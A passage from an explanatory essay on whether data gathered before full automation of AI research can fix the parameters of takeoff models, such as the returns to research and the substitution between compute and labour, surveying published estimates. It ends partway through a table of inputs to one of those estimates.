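# Can data from before full research automation fix the parameters of AI takeoff models?

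## What must a takeoff model know, and what does it mean for data to reveal it?

*Takeoff* means the transition from AI systems that roughly match human experts to systems that far surpass them. Takeoff models are sets of equations for forecasting how fast and how far that transition goes. Many of these forecasts depend on the full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do every task in the field at least as well as human researchers. AI systems already do part of this work. After full automation they would do all of it, so each improvement in AI would also improve the researchers, which might speed up further progress.

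The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". People who model the process today are less certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways full automation could fail to produce an explosion. New ideas may get harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them, or the research may run short of something that better software cannot supply, such as computing power.

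Which of these happens depends on a few numbers, and nobody has yet seen a fully automated AI laboratory in which to measure them. Forecasters must either estimate them from pre-automation data, which means anything they can observe before full automation, or guess. Determining whether such data could ever supply the numbers requires the equations that most takeoff models share and the statistical concept of identifiability.

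### A loop that can speed up or die away

We first assume that hardware never changes. In this literature, *software* means nearly everything else that makes an AI system good, including the algorithms, the training data, the fine-tuning after the main training run, and the programs engineers build around the finished model. Software efficiency, written A, is the amount of AI capability or AI labour that a fixed amount of computing power yields. If A doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns, and those researchers can look for further improvements.

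*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a worked example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers' worth of discoveries are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to produce it. If the one after that takes eighteen papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

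If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, and each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months, which is absurd as a forecast but shows how strong the loop can be. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up only when the work per doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

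### The common model, step by step

Most takeoff models state this loop with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the pace at which software efficiency, A, improves. R is research effort, the combined input from people, AI systems and the computing power they use for experiments. The constant δ only sets the scale. λ (lambda) is the percentage rise in the pace of improvement when research effort rises by 1%. It falls below 1 when people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.5, doubling research effort raises the pace by about 41%. β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of A, which is δ · R^λ · A^(−β). With β at 1, doubling A therefore halves the growth rate for a given research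 effort.

The two exponents combine into one number, the returns to research, r = λ/β. Suppose research effort R and software efficiency A each grow at a constant rate, which economists call balanced growth. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. On this path, each doubling of research effort therefore produces r doublings of software efficiency. In Forethought's example, r is about 0.63 in the version that fades and about 1.7 in the version that runs away.

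Research effort needs a formula of its own, because AI research consumes both thinking and experiments. Write L for research labour, the thinking, and K for experimental compute, the computing power that goes into testing ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine them with a standard tool of economics, the constant-elasticity (CES) function:

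R = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The key parameter is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour replaces compute. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its compute per researcher by σ%. When σ = 1, the formula reduces to the Cobb–Douglas form, K^γ · L^(1−γ). In AI research, σ could be high because good researchers can save compute by choosing better experiments, running them at small scale and stopping them early. But it could also be low, because ideas eventually have to be tested, and testing them requires compute.

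Full automation changes what determines L. Before it, L depends mostly on how many people laboratories hire, and nothing in the equation for A feeds back into hiring. After it, a laboratory can run as many AI researchers as its chips allow, and that number rises in proportion to A, so A feeds back into its own growth through L. The proportionality assumes that training and running a system become more efficient together, as they have tended to do. Analysts mostly measure A by how little compute it takes to *train* a system to a given level, but the size of the AI workforce depends on how little compute a trained system needs to *run*.

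Modellers usually hold compute fixed at this stage to isolate the effect of software. But chip supply would probably keep growing, and AI revenue would pay for more chips, so a forecast with fixed hardware tends to underestimate the pace of AI progress.

The last piece is a ceiling, the highest software efficiency attainable on given hardware. Some ceilings are near and easy to see. Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code already using half of what a chip can deliver can improve at most twofold. Nobody knows where the ceiling lies for software as a whole. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models it by lowering r, the returns to research, by an equal step at each doubling of A until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress therefore starts to slow well before the ceiling, when r drops below 1. If r starts at 2, this happens halfway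 to the ceiling, counted in doublings; if it starts at 1.2, a sixth of the way. Forethought says the equal steps are a guess that could be too harsh or too generous.

The parameter r determines whether progress accelerates or fades once AI systems do the research, σ determines how much extra labour helps when compute is fixed, and the ceiling determines how far progress can go. Forethought's numbers illustrate the effect of r. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year, so a takeoff that fades can be fast for a while. If r is 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

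### When progress accelerates

If A rises by 1% after full automation, with compute fixed, labour also rises by 1%. Research effort rises by some fraction of that, s%, where s reflects how much of the work depends on labour at that moment. The added effort raises the growth rate of A by λs%, while the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas lowers it by β%. Progress accelerates if λs is greater than β, which for positive β is the same as r × s > 1. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition, that the product of three responses must exceed 1. These are the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to software efficiency.

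Everything now hangs on what happens to s as AI labour piles up, and σ settles that. The conditions that Whitfill and Wu derive for explosive growth, leaving the ceiling aside, are these:

| Elasticity of substitution | s as labour grows without limit | Explosion if | Same condition with φ = 1−β |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | falls towards 0 | β < 0 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | stays at 1−γ | (1−γ) · λ > β | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
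| σ above 1 | rises towards 1 | λ > β, that is, r > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is above 1, labour substitutes for compute well enough that compute drops out of the long-run condition and only r matters. At σ = 1, compute slows progress, sometimes heavily, but never halts it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives compute two thirds of the weight in its central estimate. With that weight, r must exceed 3 to meet the condition.

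If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, a laboratory's compute caps its research effort, however much labour it adds. People call this a compute bottleneck. Growth could then explode only if β were negative, meaning that discoveries made further discoveries easier. But in that case a constant team of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

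Even when compute limits the pace of software progress, the limit can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how fast software could progress, relative to today, with unlimited AI labour and today's compute, giving the two inputs equal weight. The maximum is twice today's pace at σ = 0.5, about 6 times at 0.71, 32 times at 0.83 and roughly 1,000 times at 0.91. Small differences in σ just below 1 therefore change the forecast greatly.

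Differences in σ also take time to show. Suppose r is 3, again with equal weights and with labour and compute starting at the same level. If σ = 1, s stays at one half, r × s is 1.5, and progress accelerates until it reaches the ceiling. If σ = 0.83, s also starts at one half and the takeoff begins in the same way, but s shrinks as labour grows. Once labour has grown 32-fold, s is down to a third, r × s has fallen to 1, and acceleration stops. Forethought argues that a σ this close to 1 would hardly matter until AI labour had grown about 100,000-fold. That may be fair for the level of research effort on a graph that spans many powers of ten, but acceleration in this example stops after only 32-fold growth.

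Symbols and terms differ between papers. Whitfill and Wu write φ where others write 1−β. Forethought writes ρ for (σ−1)/σ, so σ = 1 becomes ρ = 0 and a compute bottleneck means a negative ρ. Cunningham and colleagues use E for experimental compute and K for the compute that runs AI researchers. They also reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. They call the weaker condition, in which progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs, "self-sustaining acceleration". Growth cannot reach infinity in a model with a ceiling, so "software intelligence explosion" commonly means the weaker condition with hardware fixed.

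### Who disagrees

Forethought and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, both give substantial weight to a fast takeoff driven by software. Forethought puts the chance that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and more than ten years into one at about 20%. In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that an AI system that makes human researchers dispensable will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. The group's equations differ somewhat from the ones above. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the fastest takeoffs come from improving "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, which gets more out of the same compute. Simulated outcomes range from a takeoff of months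 to one that stalls until more compute arrives. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added the time it takes to train a new system before an improvement can take effect, and very fast takeoffs became less likely.

Several authors at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, stress compute instead. An Epoch post quoted by Forethought took a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing and concluded that a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought replied that manufacturing is a poor guide because factories have no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Yet in the same reply, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) rises 100,000-fold within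 a year on existing hardware, so the two sides disagree less than their main claims suggest. Epoch's work also contains support for both sides. *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which made an explosion look less likely than it should have, but also ignored innovations that help mainly at large training scales, which tie progress to compute.

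Much of this disagreement is about the values of r and σ in similar equations, so we might hope to settle it by measurement.

### What it takes for data to reveal a number

A parameter is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited, perfectly accurate data of that kind would determine its value. If two values would produce exactly the same data, the parameter is not identifiable, and collecting more of that data cannot distinguish them.

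Suppose someone buys one coffee and one roll at the same café every morning and keeps the receipts, which show only the total of 5 euros. The coffee may cost 3 euros and the roll 2, or the coffee 4 and the roll 1. Even ten years of receipts would fit both pairs of prices equally well. Only the sum of the prices is identifiable from these receipts. If the customer bought a second coffee one morning, the increase in the total would give the price of a coffee, and therefore of a roll.

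If laboratories always expanded compute and research labour in the same proportion, research effort in the CES formula would rise in that proportion too, whatever the value of σ. Even a perfect record of such growth would therefore be compatible with every σ from near zero upwards. Data from periods, laboratories or experiments in which labour grew and compute did not would solve this problem.

Now suppose that the proportion did vary, but only a little. With equal weights again, doubling the labour at fixed compute raises research effort by 41% if σ is 1 and by 40% if σ is 0.83. Perfect measurements could distinguish these, so σ is identifiable in principle. But nobody measures research effort or software progress to within 1%, so in practice the data would not settle the value of σ, and statisticians would call it weakly identified. More data, or cleaner data, would help here. The difference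 becomes large when the model is extrapolated. With a million times the labour, research effort rises 1,000-fold if σ is 1 and about 24-fold if it is 0.83. Economists' estimates of σ for other industries often rest on data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and Forethought calls extrapolating them over several powers of ten "truly heroic".

The last kind of failure would remain even if every past value were known exactly. Suppose the café's customer, having worked out both prices, now wants breakfast for ten thousand guests. Those prices don't determine the quote, because the café may offer a discount or have to build a second kitchen. Similarly, the relation between research inputs and software progress may change at full automation, and then even a correct estimate of the past relation would not describe the one that applies during takeoff.

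Ho and Whitfill observe that Jones wrote his equation for whole economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, while automation could multiply the inputs to AI research by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on parallel work. It implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes, although experiments take time to run and some discoveries have to wait for others. Finally, the common model treats better AI as more workers, but the workers would also become smarter, and there is little evidence on how many ordinary researchers one twice as smart would replace.

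Forethought adds a reason that directly concerns β. The records of AI software progress come from years when compute was growing fast, so researchers kept reaching new scales of compute and could make the easy discoveries at each. If hardware were fixed, they would reach no new scales, and improvements might get harder to find much more quickly than they did in those years.

A change in the relation could also favour fast takeoff. Forethought draws on Jones's hypothesis that when an ordinary industry suddenly gains workers, limited equipment holds them back until firms invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. If automated researchers reorganised their own work around abundant labour within days or weeks, σ after automation could be higher than any value observed in human laboratories.

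For this last failure, extra pre-automation data helps only when combined with an assumption about what carries over. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly assume that human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute all affect progress through the single quantity R, so what we learn about R from the history of human effort applies to AI effort too. They also suggest a way to assume less, which is to measure directly how strongly research output responds to better AI, without first working out the full formula. This could show whether progress is accelerating at the time of measurement, but not how long the acceleration would last, because the response may weaken as labour outgrows compute or as software nears its ceiling.

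## What can a record of steady progress reveal about the returns to research?

Most pre-automation data on AI research can be summarized by two yearly growth rates, one for research effort and one for software efficiency. Even if we knew both rates exactly, and Jones's equation held before and after full automation, steady growth would give us only the ratio of λ to β. Forecasting takeoff speed also requires their individual values.

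### Where the ratio comes from

In Jones's equation the growth rate of software efficiency is g_A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln g_A = ln δ + λ · ln R − β · ln A

Now differentiate with respect to time. The constant δ drops out, the derivative of ln R is the growth rate of research effort, g_R, and the derivative of ln A is g_A itself:

d ln g_A/dt = λ · g_R − β · g_A

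Under balanced growth the left side is zero, so

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

If research effort grows by 0.73 log points a year and software efficiency grows by 1.1, then dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives an r of 1.5. (Growth of 0.69 log points is a doubling, and growth of 1.1 is a tripling.) Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and Cunningham and colleagues both calculate r this way.

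We can't learn anything else about the exponents from such a record. For any positive λ, the equation fits every later year perfectly if β is λ/r and δ is chosen to match the pace of progress in the first year. Ten more years of the same trends would fit just as well, so they wouldn't help us determine λ and β separately.

Units are also a difficulty because, as Tadepalli points out, the level of technology has no natural unit. Suppose an analyst tracks AI software with an index that doubles whenever compute efficiency quadruples. The index grows half as fast as A, and β comes out twice as large, although nothing in the world is different. To get a number that doesn't depend on the choice of index, the analyst has to multiply λ/β by the response of AI labour to the index, which is 2 here. This conversion is unnecessary if A is defined as AI labour per unit of computing power. Research effort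 needs a convention too, and the usual one is that doubling every input doubles R. Without such conventions, only ratios of the exponents are meaningful.

Real progress is never perfectly steady, and the ratio is sensitive to drift. Rearranging the differentiated equation gives

g_A/g_R = r − (d ln g_A/dt)/(β · g_R)

Suppose the pace of progress has been rising by 5% a year, from 1.1 log points one year to about 1.16 the next. With g_R at 0.73, dividing the growth rates then underestimates r by about 0.11 if β is 0.6 and by 0.34 if β is 0.2. Nobody measures software progress well enough to rule out such an increase. Cunningham and colleagues consider the historical pace smooth enough to make the ratio a reasonable benchmark, but they don't expect it to hold if AI labour pushes research off its balanced path.

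### Two worlds with the same past

When compute is no bottleneck, r above 1 is the condition for acceleration, but a forecaster also needs to know the sizes of λ and β. In two example worlds, r is 1.5 and software efficiency has been growing by 1.1 log points a year, and only the sizes of λ and β differ. In both, research effort jumps 100-fold on the day of full automation and then rises in proportion to A.

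The jump multiplies the pace of progress by 100^λ. After that, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so A reaches infinity after 1/((λ−β) · g₀) years, where g₀ is the growth rate just after the jump. That rate is about 4.4 log points a year in the low-λ world and 69 in the high-λ world.

| | Low-λ world | High-λ world |
|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.6 |
| Growth of A before automation | 1.1 log points a year | 1.1 log points a year |
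| Jump in the pace of progress | 4-fold | 63-fold |
| First doubling of A after the jump | 56 days | 3.3 days |
| Thousandfold rise in A | 14 months | 15 days |
| A reaches infinity | 2.3 years | 17.5 days |

The last row shows the equation's result without any bottleneck, ceiling or training delay, so it is not a forecast. The thousandfold row is more useful. A thousandfold rise would have taken a little over six years at the old pace. Both worlds speed up a lot, but governments have a year to respond in one and two weeks in the other.

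Whether r exceeds 1 matters less over the first year or two than its prominence in the literature suggests. A third hypothetical world has λ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, again with past growth of 1.1 log points a year. The pace of progress there jumps 63-fold at automation and then slows steadily, but the jump is large enough to produce a thousandfold rise in about three months. This world stays ahead of the low-λ world for about 21 months, even though progress in the low-λ world accelerates throughout.

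Many illustrations of takeoff depend on an unstated value of λ. In Forethought's example, r is 3 and the fifth doubling takes 4.8 days, which fits the equation only if λ is 1. If λ were 0.3 and r still 3, that doubling would take about 17 days.

Theory does not determine λ either. Ordinary production has a natural benchmark, because a firm that doubles all its inputs can do the same thing twice and get twice the output. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research has no such benchmark, because a second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. So λ could be well below 1. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates of the exponent on research input, ranging from 0.10 to 0.85 and based mostly on patents and national economies. If research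 effort rose 100-fold, the pace of progress would rise 1.6-fold at the low end of that range and 50-fold at the high end.

### What would tell the worlds apart

An overnight doubling of research effort would distinguish the low-λ world from the high-λ world. The pace of progress would immediately jump by 23% in the low-λ world and by 87% in the high-λ world, then slow again as new ideas became harder to find.

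Laboratories can't double overnight, but they can start to grow faster. Suppose g_R rises from 0.73 to 1 and stays there. Progress in both worlds eventually settles at 1.5 log points a year, because r is the same. What differs is how long it takes to get there. Multiplying the differentiated equation by g_A gives

dg_A/dt = g_A · (λ · g_R − β · g_A)

Under this equation, the remaining gap shrinks at the rate λ · g_R close to the new resting point. The gap falls by about 63% every 3.3 years in the low-λ world and every 1.1 years in the high-λ world. An observer who knew when the growth rate of research effort changed could infer λ from the speed of the adjustment, then use r to calculate β.

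The numerical difference is modest, though. Two years after the change, software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year in the low-λ world and 4.1-fold in the high-λ world. After three years it has risen 38-fold and 56-fold respectively, compared with 27-fold if nothing had changed. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of recent software progress that range from about threefold to tenfold a year, a much wider spread than the gap an observer would have to detect.

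The same change also makes the simple ratio misleading for a while. Right after effort speeds up, g_A/g_R drops from 1.5 to 1.1, because progress has not yet responded. Two years later it is back to 1.41 in the high-λ world but only to 1.25 in the low-λ world. Estimating r from the ratio of recent growth rates during such a period therefore gives too low a value, and if λ is low the error lasts for years. The error is hard to spot when the two growth rates come from different periods. Tadepalli flags the problem in his own calculation, which compares the growth of research labour since late 2022 with a measure of inference efficiency from April 2024 to November 2025.

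### Was the boom after 2022 such a change?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the leading laboratories quickly gained money and people. Their staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

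Fast growth in research effort isn't enough to estimate λ, however. The growth rate has to change, and the evidence that it did is less clear. The computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, with no obvious break in 2022. Staff numbers are more likely to show a change, but the result depends on which firms we count. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives annual growth of 2.4-fold at Anthropic and twofold at OpenAI, but only 1.4-fold at DeepMind, the oldest of the three. A researcher who leaves Google for a young laboratory adds to that laboratory's headcount but not to the field's. So research effort across the field probably accelerated less than the newest firms' figures suggest. AI labour has also grown quickly since 2025, which makes any change in the growth of total effort even harder to measure.

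The record of research output has two conflicting readings. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, compares three estimates and finds that they roughly agree: the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. One estimate covers training from 2012 to 2023, and another covers the price of running open models in 2024 and 2025. If these two measure the same thing, progress hardly changed pace after the boom began. That would mean either that λ is low or that total research effort never sped up much.

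The other reading comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the least training compute with which any model has yet reached a given capability, and finds that this fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The increase from the earlier threefold a year looks like a response to the boom, but it is too large for a high λ alone to explain. With r at 1.5, even an instant adjustment to a 16-fold pace would require research effort to grow more than sixfold a year. Much of the difference is probably because only the 16- to 60-fold figure includes training after the main run.

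The steady reading is also weak evidence, because the estimate for open models in 2024 and 2025 has a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year, which easily includes the rates in both of our worlds. The boom may well have been the right kind of event for measuring λ, but nobody has measured either side of it well enough.

### What better statistics can recover

Dividing two growth rates is the crudest method available. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys three others: linear regression on the logarithms, maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference. The first two use the record's fluctuations as well as its trend. Jones's equation has three unknowns, so with a simple noise term, four observations would in principle be enough, provided that effort and output don't move in lockstep.

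In the American economy, productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step between 1948 and 2014, with a correlation of 0.974 on logarithmic scales. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective sample size for separating λ from β by 1 − ρ². The 67 annual figures are therefore about as informative as three would be if the two series were uncorrelated. They estimate λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. The ratio of the two can be estimated much more precisely, but only by assuming that λ is above zero. A test could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that this measure of research effort had no effect on productivity.

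Data from computer chess were more informative. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, have logged both its strength and the number of tests they run on proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in playing strength into compute savings and used the number of tests per day as the measure of effort. Because testing rose and fell over the years while the engine kept improving, they could estimate the two exponents separately. They found a λ of about 0.39 and a β of about 0.48, with standard errors below 0.1, and this time they could reject a λ of zero.

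The chess record also shows that the simple ratio can be badly wrong. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which would make r about 2.4, but the full estimate is 0.83. The adjustment formula explains the difference. With λ at 0.39 and effort growing by 23% a year, the gap between actual and balanced growth takes about eleven years to shrink by 63%, and the whole record is barely that long. Stockfish was still improving faster than its testing effort could sustain, so the ratio included temporary growth and overstated the returns to research. A similar error in AI could lead a forecaster to put r on the wrong side of 1.

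Most AI software has no record of progress as detailed as the one for chess, and often the only data is an average growth rate over several years. Bayesian inference can still produce an estimate, because it starts from a prior, a range of values judged plausible in advance, and uses the data to narrow it. Erdil and colleagues tried this on four fields, including computer vision. A single growth rate narrowed r considerably, as expected from the balanced-growth formula. For λ in computer vision, the 90% interval still ran from 0.29 to 6.0. With that range, a 100-fold rise in research effort could increase progress by anything from fourfold to a trillionfold. Any more precise estimate of λ from data like these would get its added precision from the prior.

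### When progress drives effort

Laboratories and their investors put money where they expect results, so research effort depends partly on how easy discoveries are. The analysis so far has ignored this. Suppose an unexpected breakthrough makes discoveries easier for a few years, which in the equation means a higher δ. Investors notice and pay for more researchers, so effort and progress rise together. The regression then attributes gains from the breakthrough to the new researchers, and the estimate of λ is too high. The boom after 2022 is a likely example, since much of the money arrived because ChatGPT had already impressed people.

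The bias can also go the other way. A laboratory that wants to keep up a certain pace hires more people when ideas run short and fewer when they come easily. Effort is then highest when discoveries are hardest, so estimates of λ come out too low. If the laboratory adjusted its hiring perfectly, its progress would be steady whatever the value of λ, and an outsider could mistake this for balanced growth.

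Influences outside the measured effort can distort even the ratio. Suppose ideas from neighbouring fields would raise the pace of AI software progress by 5% a year if effort and difficulty stood still. In the low-λ world, with growth still steady, the ratio is then 1.84 when r is really 1.5. In the extreme case, λ is zero and all progress comes from elsewhere, but dividing the growth rates still gives a plausible value for r. The failure to reject a λ of zero for the American economy therefore matters, because we can't tell from two smooth trends whether one caused the other.

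Economists usually deal with reverse causation by finding an *instrument*, something that changes research effort but affects progress in no other way. A change in visa rules that suddenly kept researchers out might come close. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument in computer chess but found none that had enough data and convincingly affected progress only through effort. In frontier AI, the obvious candidates also affect progress in other ways. A chip shortage would reduce how many experiments a laboratory could run, but it would also limit the size of its training runs, and some algorithmic improvements help mainly in large runs. Measured software progress would slow for both reasons, and the record would not show how much of the slowdown came from the lost experiments.

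## What have estimates of the returns to research found, and how far can they be trusted?

Despite these problems, analysts have published estimates of r. Most of the central values lie between 0.8 and 4, and most of the intervals include 1. Even when compute is no obstacle, progress accelerates after full automation only if r is greater than 1.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Central r | Interval |
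|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Forethought | AI software, by judgement | none | 1–4 |
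| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, from paper counts | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, from paper counts | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, from OpenAI's inputs | 0.96 | none |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The intervals for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate cover 95% of the probability, and the other statistical intervals cover 90%.

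The rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates share data. Erdil and colleagues use the finding that the compute needed to classify images halved every nine months, and so does Tadepalli. Forethought's range starts from Erdil and colleagues' results. Tadepalli also relies on OpenAI's staff numbers, as do Ho and Whitfill.

### Early estimates from other kinds of software

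For the four fields other than chess, Erdil and colleagues compared the average growth rate of efficiency with growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. They had especially little evidence for the efficiency growth rate of logic solvers. They combined another paper's remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware.

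The prior for r had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from about 0.03 to 37, and the results depended partly on the prior for the initial pace of progress. For linear programming, dividing the growth rates gives an r of 1.51, while the Bayesian median is 1.08.

Forethought also estimated r for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which makes r about 4. But few programmers work on inventing algorithms, and Forethought gives this figure little weight.

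Forethought then raised its estimates. It reckoned that counting fine-tuning, better tools around the model and faster running could as much as double r, and that counting new abilities could perhaps double it again. These adjustments are guesses, and they account for much of the gap between 1 and 4. Forethought lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed compute. Its later report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

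### Paper counts and OpenAI's accounts

Ho and Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to language models, using published papers to measure research effort. Their estimate of 1.89 is the only one for modern AI whose statistical interval lies entirely above 1. For reinforcement learning, their interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) turned these results into a forecast. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

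A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, however. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of discovery 2.6-fold, although duplicated work ought to keep the increase below twofold. Ho and Whitfill also consider exponents above 1 unrealistic, and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than its two parts. That hope is reasonable, but the forecast uses the two parts separately. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take more than three and a half years.

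Paper counts also leave out the computing power that researchers use. Ho and Whitfill therefore made another estimate from OpenAI's spending and staff between 2022 and 2025. If research effort combines compute and labour, its growth rate is a weighted average of theirs:

g_R = ε · g_K + (1−ε) · g_L = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

Here g_K is the growth of OpenAI's spending on compute and g_L the growth of its staff, both in log points a year. The weight ε is the percentage rise in research effort when compute rises by 1%. In competitive markets, ε should equal compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, a compute share of 59%. A more careful count, which includes stock compensation and excludes staff who do no research, gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill took the average, 0.67.

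They estimate that software efficiency grows by 1.1 log points a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or just above 0.95. The exact compute share has little effect on r, which is 0.99 with a share of 59% and 0.93 with 75%.

Compute's share matters far more once compute stops growing. With two thirds of the Cobb–Douglas weight on compute, r has to exceed 3, or equivalently r/3 has to exceed 1. Dividing by 3 lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, the one for vision from 1.26 to 0.42, and the one from OpenAI's accounts from 0.96 to 0.32. Even the top of the interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07, barely above 1.

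The same estimates support a software intelligence explosion if compute does not limit research, but are strong evidence against one under the Cobb–Douglas formula. Forethought only halved its range to allow for fixed compute. Neither the Cobb–Douglas reduction nor Forethought's comes from observations of research in which labour grew and compute did not.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Jones's equation treats better AI simply as more workers. Tadepalli objects that, by the same logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

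Tadepalli's model treats AI research as a large collection of tasks. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI systems can do. *Efficiency* is how much research they do per unit of computing power on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks faster and faster, but research has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips supply the same amount of AI labor, which is spread over more tasks.

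Each condition has its own version of r:

r_E = λη/β > 1 (efficiency returns)

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1 (capability returns)

When the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. The parameter σ, which is below 1 in this model, measures how easily one research task substitutes for another. The lower σ is, the more the remaining human tasks hold research back, and the faster capability has to improve. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, halving the human-only share raises the most that research could achieve with unlimited AI labour about sixfold. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

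Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives efficiency returns of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the *time horizon*, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system succeeds on half the time. The longest horizon of any system has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

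Tadepalli converts task length into a share of tasks by assuming that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human work. The central estimate of that fraction is 60%. Compute also contributed to the longer horizons, so he counts only the 46% of horizon growth that he attributes to software. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

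The table lists the six inputs, with rates in log points a year. The last column shows how much of the variance in whether an explosion occurs would disappear if we knew that input's exact value.

| Input | Central value | Range | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
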